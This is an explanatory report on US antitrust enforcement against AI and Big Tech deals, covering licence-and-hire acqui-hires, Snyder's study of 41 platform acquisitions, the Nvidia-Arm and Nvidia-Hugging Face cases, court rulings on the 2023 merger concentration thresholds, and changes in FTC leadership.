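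### Should licence-and-hire deals require a filing?

The case for requiring notification is that these deals can remove a competitor before the agencies know about them. In their request for comment, the FTC and DOJ describe start-ups left "intact but not competitively viable". The buyer may pay as much as it would for the whole company, and the investors get their money back much as in a sale. If the start-up keeps its name and patents but loses the people who were developing its next product, customers lose an alternative.

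Defenders of these deals reply that engineers are free to change jobs, and that a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology available to others. The deals can also bring the technology to customers sooner, since Groq, for example, would have needed years to build a sales network like Nvidia's. Some of the start-ups may have had poor prospects anyway. Inflection and Adept were trying to train large models against far richer companies, and the buyers may have rescued useful work from failing businesses.

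The companies left behind have fared differently. Character.AI still runs its app. In July 2025, Google paid $2.4 billion to license technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hire its leaders. Another AI company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days. Groq has been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web. The fundraising is evidence that Groq kept something of value, but not that it can still design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Because a company can keep its name or app after it stops developing the product that made it a rival, the agencies would need to know whether that development continues.

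A rule is hard to write, even for someone who thinks one is needed. Weingarten (2026) reported in *'Acqui-hire issue' a focus for Ferguson* that FTC chairman Ferguson has publicly discussed the problem. A test based on the share of staff hired would be simple, but a cut-off of half would catch Inflection and Adept and miss Character.AI, where Google hired fewer than a quarter of the staff. A rule covering any deal that combines a licence with hiring a founder would catch all three, but also many small, harmless deals.

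Payments to the start-up or its investors might be a better guide, because a company that recruits engineers normally pays the engineers, not their former employer. The FTC could require a filing when a buyer pays more than $133.9 million for a licence and hires the start-up's leaders in the same deal. That would cover the four licence deals in the table, but Meta's purchase of Scale shares would need a separate rule on non-voting stock. The rule would probably add few filings to the 2,000 or more that the agencies already receive each year, so it should be easier to defend on cost than the longer form.

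A rule based on payments to the start-up would face a legal challenge. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act lets the FTC define its terms but covers only voting securities and assets, and companies would argue that a non-exclusive licence and a group of employees are neither. Companies could also avoid the rule by paying researchers directly. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million each. It paid their employers nothing, so the rule would not apply.

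## What agencies and courts have done with AI and technology deals

A filing gives the agencies time and documents, but they still have to decide whether to sue. Google reported its $32 billion purchase of Wiz, whose security software works on several providers' clouds. The Justice Department reviewed the deal and let it through. Between January 2024 and June 2026, neither agency sued to stop any deal that the five largest technology platforms began.

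### Forty-one deals and no lawsuit

That finding comes from Snyder (2026), *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*. Edward Snyder, an economist at the Yale School of Management, searched merger filings, company accounts, news reports and a database of start-up deals and found 41 transactions: 13 by Alphabet, eight by Apple, seven each by Amazon and Meta, and six by Microsoft.

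Six of the deals were purchases large enough to require a filing unless exempt, and three were licence-and-hire deals of similar value. Snyder treats the other 32 as below the filing threshold, though they appear to include Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI. He also lists the start-up Galileo AI twice. Neither mistake changes the main result.

He then asked whether the agencies had passed up real opportunities. He picked ten deals that included at least one by each platform, covered both the Biden and Trump administrations, and mixed ordinary purchases with licence-and-hire deals. He compared each with Guideline 4 (potential entrants), Guideline 6 (dominant firms) or Guideline 9, which covers platforms that connect different groups of users, such as app developers and phone owners. Each deal seemed to fit the guideline he compared it with. Wiz, for example, served customers of Amazon's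 and Microsoft's clouds as well as Google's, so after buying it Google could offer its rivals' customers worse terms.

This is a low bar, as Snyder partly acknowledges by saying he is not predicting that the agencies would have won. He chose the ten deals partly because they looked like candidates for these guidelines, and Guideline 9 is broad enough to cover almost anything that makes a platform more useful. The same facts can also support a deal. Meta bought Rivos, a start-up that had worked on Meta's own AI chips, to depend less on Nvidia. Other platforms lost access to Rivos's designers, but the deal may also have given Nvidia a stronger competitor.

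The study also provides little information about the Herfindahl thresholds. Snyder did not calculate market shares, and three of the four guidelines he focuses on do not mention the index. Most of the targets were start-ups with few sales, so buying them would probably have added far less than 100 points to the index in any market.

### Alphabet's eight AI deals

The fourth of those provisions, Guideline 8, lets the agencies challenge a series of acquisitions as a whole. Snyder thinks eight Alphabet deals gave the agencies a clear chance to use it.

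| Date | Target | Main product | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Cameyo | Software for running Windows programs on other devices | Undisclosed |
| August 2024 | Character.AI | Chatbots | $2.7 billion, for a licence and staff |
| September 2024 | Evaluable AI | Tools for testing language models | Undisclosed |
| November 2024 | MutableAI | Tools for documenting and analysing code | Undisclosed |
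| November 2024 and May 2025 | Galileo AI | Software that designs app screens | Undisclosed |
| July 2025 | Windsurf | Coding assistant | $2.4 billion, for a licence and staff |
| October 2025 | Atlantic Quantum | Hardware for quantum computers | Undisclosed |
| March 2026 (completed) | Wiz | Cloud security | $32 billion |

Snyder puts the total at more than $40 billion, but the three prices in his table add up to $37.1 billion, and Wiz accounts for 86 percent of that.

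His best evidence of harm concerns Cameyo, whose software used to work across many kinds of device. Google relaunched it as a product for its own ChromeOS devices. Existing customers have contracts of at most 36 months that do not renew automatically, and when these end, they must either adopt Google's devices or find another supplier. The agencies could not have documented this harm when Google announced the purchase.

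The series of deals as a whole is harder to challenge. Guideline 8 covers acquisitions in the same or related lines of business, but quantum hardware, cloud security and coding tools are connected mainly by Google wanting them all for AI. Snyder also overstates the Windsurf deal when he writes that it turned the coding assistant into a Google asset, since Cognition bought the rest of the company.

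Guideline 8 would be more useful to the agencies if the targets competed with the buyer. Suppose a firm with 40 percent of a market buys five rivals, one after another, with 0.5 percent each. No single purchase adds more than 42 points to the index, but together they add 205. The agencies could argue that the series exceeds a threshold even though no individual deal does. Between July and December 2025, Meta bought three start-ups working on speech and recorded conversation. Those purchases come closer to this pattern, but nobody has published the sales figures needed to test it.

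### Why the agencies did not sue

Snyder's explanation is that courts want evidence that does not exist when companies announce a deal. In a merger of direct competitors, the agencies can measure current prices, sales and market shares. To show that a start-up would have grown into a serious rival, they have to prove what would have happened without the merger. The economic models behind the newer guidelines don't solve this problem, because they predict harm under some conditions and benefits under others.

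Two rulings from 2023 support him. Judge Edward Davila let Meta buy Within, which made a virtual-reality fitness app, because the FTC had not shown that Meta would otherwise have entered that market. He accepted that the market was highly concentrated, but this did not help the FTC prove that Meta would have entered it. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley later refused to block Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, relying heavily on Microsoft's ten-year promises to keep supplying *Call of Duty* to competitors.

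Snyder contrasts these cases with lawsuits under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolisation. In those lawsuits, the agencies can present years of evidence of a company's conduct, as the Justice Department did when it won its case over Google's search business in August 2024. He concludes that such lawsuits should be the main way to apply the newer theories. But waiting for evidence is also risky, since the FTC lost its case against Meta after the market had changed.

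A more recent merger ruling suggests that courts will sometimes accept evidence about a future market. On January 9, 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras temporarily blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, a medical device start-up. Arnold & Porter notes that no product in the market had received clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Edwards and JenaValve both had devices in clinical trials, so the judge could identify the likely competitors without sales figures. Chip orders, training schedules and test results could similarly help identify likely competitors among AI developers.

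Snyder considers three other explanations and finds each weaker than his own. One is that the guidelines deterred the platforms from proposing their most harmful deals. He doubts this because the guidelines do not bind courts and several very large deals went ahead, though he admits he cannot rule it out.

His largest example gives some reason to take deterrence seriously. Wiz turned down a $23 billion offer from Google in July 2024, reportedly in part because of antitrust concerns, and accepted $32 billion the following March, under a new administration. Amazon dropped its purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in January 2024, after European regulators objected and while the FTC was still investigating. The study leaves that deal out because it began in 2022. It also cannot count purchases that were never announced. No platform has announced a full takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic. The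 platforms' lawyers may have warned against it, but the price or the developers' wish to stay independent could also be the reason.

Another possibility is that gaps in the filing rules left the agencies without the time and information they needed. Snyder replies that they can challenge unreported deals and could read about these in the press. But a press release contains no internal forecasts, and the engineers may change employers the day it appears. Snyder also says that Apple's $2 billion purchase of the Israeli start-up Q.ai required no filing because Q.ai's sales were too small, but that test does not apply to a deal of this size. If Apple did not file, the exemption for foreign companies with little US business is a more likely reason. Still, gaps in the rules cannot explain why the department cleared the Wiz deal.

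The last alternative explanation is a change in priorities under President Trump. Snyder observes that the Biden administration had 13 months to use its new guidelines against these platforms and brought no such case either. The Trump administration also took the FTC's Meta case to trial. Snyder accepts that the Trump administration's desire to lead China in AI could make the agencies more reluctant to bring such cases in future.

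More than one of these explanations can be true. Gaps in the filing rules fit Character.AI and Windsurf best, while a lack of evidence fits Wiz. Many of the smaller deals may have been harmless.

Snyder also gives too little weight to how rare merger challenges are. The agencies acted against 16 of the 2,006 deals that companies reported in fiscal year 2025, or 0.8 percent. If each of the 41 platform deals had independently faced that risk, there would have been about a 72 percent chance that the agencies challenged none of them. Even at a 5 percent risk per deal, the chance would have been about 12 percent. The record is good evidence against an aggressive campaign to stop platform acquisitions, but it does not rule out a modest increase in enforcement.

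The sample also omits Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia is a particularly important omission because the agencies have looked hard at its deals.

### Nvidia and Arm

In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia from buying the British company Arm from the Japanese investor SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm designs processor technology and licenses it to chip makers, including many that compete with Nvidia. The FTC argued that Nvidia could restrict those rivals' access to Arm's designs, learn their confidential plans, and steer Arm's research away from projects that threatened Nvidia's own products. The complaint focused on chips for driver-assistance systems, networking chips for data centres, and Arm-based processors for cloud providers.

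The FTC's theory of harm in its challenge to Nvidia's proposed acquisition of Arm was mainly vertical and did not rely on the change in the Herfindahl index. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, before a trial, citing regulatory obstacles. British and European authorities had also opened detailed investigations, so the outcome can't be attributed to the FTC alone.

The case shows that a merger can run into serious trouble without coming near the thresholds. It also fits Snyder's explanation fairly well. Chip makers already depended on Arm, so the FTC could examine existing licences and ask existing customers about alternatives. If the target were a start-up with no important customers yet, the agencies would have much less to examine.

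### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The Herfindahl index mattered more when the Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations. Snyder notes that the complaint cited Guideline 1, which contains the concentration thresholds, and also relied on the loss of direct competition between the two firms.

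The department said that the merged company and Cisco, the market leader, would together have more than 70 percent of the US market. That combined share alone puts the index above 1,800, because two firms that split 70 percent equally contribute 2,450 points (35² + 35²) and any unequal split contributes more.

The Justice Department settled in June 2025, days before trial. HPE agreed to sell its Instant On wireless business and to license some of Juniper's network-management software to competitors. Critics objected that Instant On mainly served smaller businesses, while the complaint was about large customers. The department dismissed two senior antitrust officials the following month. One of them, Roger Alford, later accused lobbyists of corrupting the settlement, and the department denied it. High concentration helped the government bring a conventional case but did not guarantee a strong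 remedy.

The FTC also challenged a deal between direct competitors that year, the $35 billion purchase of Ansys by Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips. It allowed the deal after the companies agreed to sell off overlapping products. Snyder reads the complaint as mainly about the loss of direct competition and the risk of coordination. He argues that both technology cases could have been brought under the 2010 guidelines.

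### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's largest pending acquisition is Hugging Face, which runs a website where more than 18 million developers and researchers share over 3 million AI models and 500,000 datasets. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the $12.93 billion agreement on September 3, 2026, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). He promised that users would remain free to choose their own models, clouds and chips.

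The Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face deal would let the company "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials also want to know whether Nvidia could use Hugging Face to hurt competitors. The questions are part of an investigation that began under President Biden.

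*报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, 鲍's Chinese-language account of the Reuters report, says that investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD, which makes software for scheduling work on supercomputers, and Run:ai, whose software helps companies use AI chips more efficiently. Officials are reportedly asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. The article adds that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and need not lead to a lawsuit.

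The thresholds would probably not trigger a presumption against the Hugging Face deal. Hugging Face does not make AI chips, so Nvidia's share of that market would stay the same. The companies overlap slightly in hosting models, because Nvidia has its own catalogue. If Hugging Face had 90 percent of a market for hosting open models, the purchase would add more than 100 points to the Herfindahl index only if Nvidia had over 0.56 percent. The department might be able to prove such a share, but it would first have to define a narrow market and decide whether to measure shares by models, downloads or revenue.

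A foreclosure case looks more promising. Nvidia could make Hugging Face's tools work best on its own chips, or delay support for AMD's and Google's. It might also see which models and chips developers were starting to use. If favouring its own hardware protected 1 percent of its roughly $190 billion in yearly data-centre sales, Nvidia would keep about $1.4 billion a year in gross profit, more than a tenth of what it is paying for Hugging Face.

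Nvidia's ability to do this is less certain. Developers can copy open models to other sites, and many would notice if their software suddenly worked badly on a competitor's chips, though small delays would be harder to detect. Nvidia says its money and engineers would make the site more reliable, which could benefit everyone who uses the site.

Huang's promises resemble those that helped Microsoft in the Activision case, but Microsoft signed long-term agreements with companies that wanted access to its games. Huang gave no end date and no way for a competitor to enforce his promises. The department could require binding commitments in any settlement, but someone would then have to monitor whether Hugging Face supported rivals' new chips as quickly and as well as Nvidia's.

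The companies still hope to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). As of December 4, 2026, regulators had not yet cleared it.

### What judges have done with the 2023 thresholds

No court has yet ruled on a proposed purchase of a frontier model developer, so the best evidence about the thresholds comes from other industries. The table compares four mergers.

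| Merger and year of ruling | Market | Concentration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapestry and Capri, 2024 | "Accessible luxury" handbags | HHI of 3,646 after an increase of 1,499 | The judge blocked it |
| Novant and two Community Health hospitals, 2024 | Hospital care near Charlotte, North Carolina | Above the 2010 and 2023 thresholds, according to both sides' experts | The judge allowed it, but an appeals court paused it and Novant withdrew |
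| Kroger and Albertsons, 2024 | Local supermarkets | Above both sets of thresholds in numerous local markets | The judge blocked it |
| Henkel and Liquid Nails, 2026 | Construction adhesives sold in shops | Merged share of 80%, according to the FTC | The judge blocked it |

In the handbag case, the judge called the 2023 thresholds persuasive and quoted them: an index above 1,800 and an increase of more than 100 points. They did not affect the result, because the merger also far exceeded the 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200. It would have raised the index by 1,499 points to 3,646. The increase implies that the firms' combined share was at least 55 percent, and the resulting index implies that it was at most 60 percent. The market would have looked highly concentrated after the merger under any version of the guidelines since 1982.

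The supermarket and hospital mergers also exceeded both the 2010 and 2023 thresholds. When Covington reviewed the decisions in October 2025, the agencies had not fully litigated any merger that exceeded only the 2023 thresholds. Some judges in early 2024 did not apply the 2023 guidelines, because the parties had relied on the 2010 version or had not had a chance to address the new one.

The Henkel case did not test the lower thresholds either. The FTC told the court that the merged company would have 80 percent of retail sales, according to Law360's *$725M Liquid Nails Deal Would Harm Market, FTC Tells Judge*. That share alone would add 6,400 points to the HHI. Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel’s Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026) describes the case as a straightforward argument about two leading brands that competed closely.

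If OpenAI bought Anthropic, the merged firm would have an estimated 67 percent of business spending on models, so the agencies could cite the handbag ruling with some confidence. The precedents would help them much less if Microsoft bought Oracle, because the estimates put that deal only just above the thresholds, and only if the market excludes Chinese providers. A challenge to that deal would test the 2023 figures, but it could fail on market definition before a judge had to decide whether 1,800 was the right threshold.

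Merging companies can also propose a remedy when a deal would leave the market highly concentrated. In November 2025 a federal judge in Illinois let the investment firm GTCR buy Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, after the companies proposed to sell part of the business to another firm. An AI company could offer to sell a product line or license a model. The court would then have to decide whether the buyer or licensee had the staff, data and computing capacity to compete, which market shares do not measure.

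The Kroger decision may also help the agencies bring cases about competition for AI researchers. The FTC argued that the merger would reduce competition for workers as well as for shoppers. The judge accepted that antitrust law can protect competition for labour, but found too little evidence of harm to block the merger on that ground alone. If two frontier developers merged, the agencies could examine how often the two companies had tried to hire the same people. The agencies might also calculate a concentration index for hiring, but they would have difficulty deciding which universities, start-ups and other technology companies belonged in the market.

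### New leaders and a harder route to court

The people who decide whether to bring such cases changed in 2026. Gail Slater, who had led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division for less than a year, stepped down on February 12, and Omeed Assefi became its acting head. In April, Arnold & Porter reported that the FTC had only two of its usual five commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans.

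The president has also gained more control over the FTC. In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the agency's commissioners are no longer independent of presidential authority, according to Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC*. This could matter a great deal for AI mergers, because promoting American AI is a presidential priority. When reporters asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to discuss the deal but said it would keep prioritising the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. However, 鲍 found no sign that Trump was personally involved in the Nvidia investigation.

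Ferguson's decision to bring merger challenges only in federal court has made the two agencies more alike. He argues that rulings are more credible when the accusing agency does not also decide the case, and that the change avoids constitutional challenges to the FTC's own tribunal. In September he warned companies that fighting the policy could make "your life more difficult", according to Law360's *FTC's Ferguson*.

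The change may make it harder for the FTC to stop a deal on uncertain evidence. The temporary block the FTC used to seek requires less evidence than a permanent one, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. Arnold & Porter expects a smaller practical difference, because judges already looked closely at whether the FTC was likely to win, and companies often abandoned a deal after a temporary block.

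ION Analytics' *FTC dropping administrative route likely to lengthen litigation, reopen ‘one agency’ question* warns that cases may also take longer. The Henkel case took about eight months from complaint to judgment. In an AI merger, a frontier developer could release a new model in that time, and both sides would have to update their market share estimates before the judge ruled.

The FTC's new approach will not affect the Hugging Face review, which the Justice Department is handling. It would matter more if Microsoft tried to buy OpenAI, because in 2024 the agencies reportedly agreed that the FTC would take the lead on those two companies. The FTC would then have to prove at trial that the merger was likely to harm competition, even if most of the evidence concerned unreleased models.
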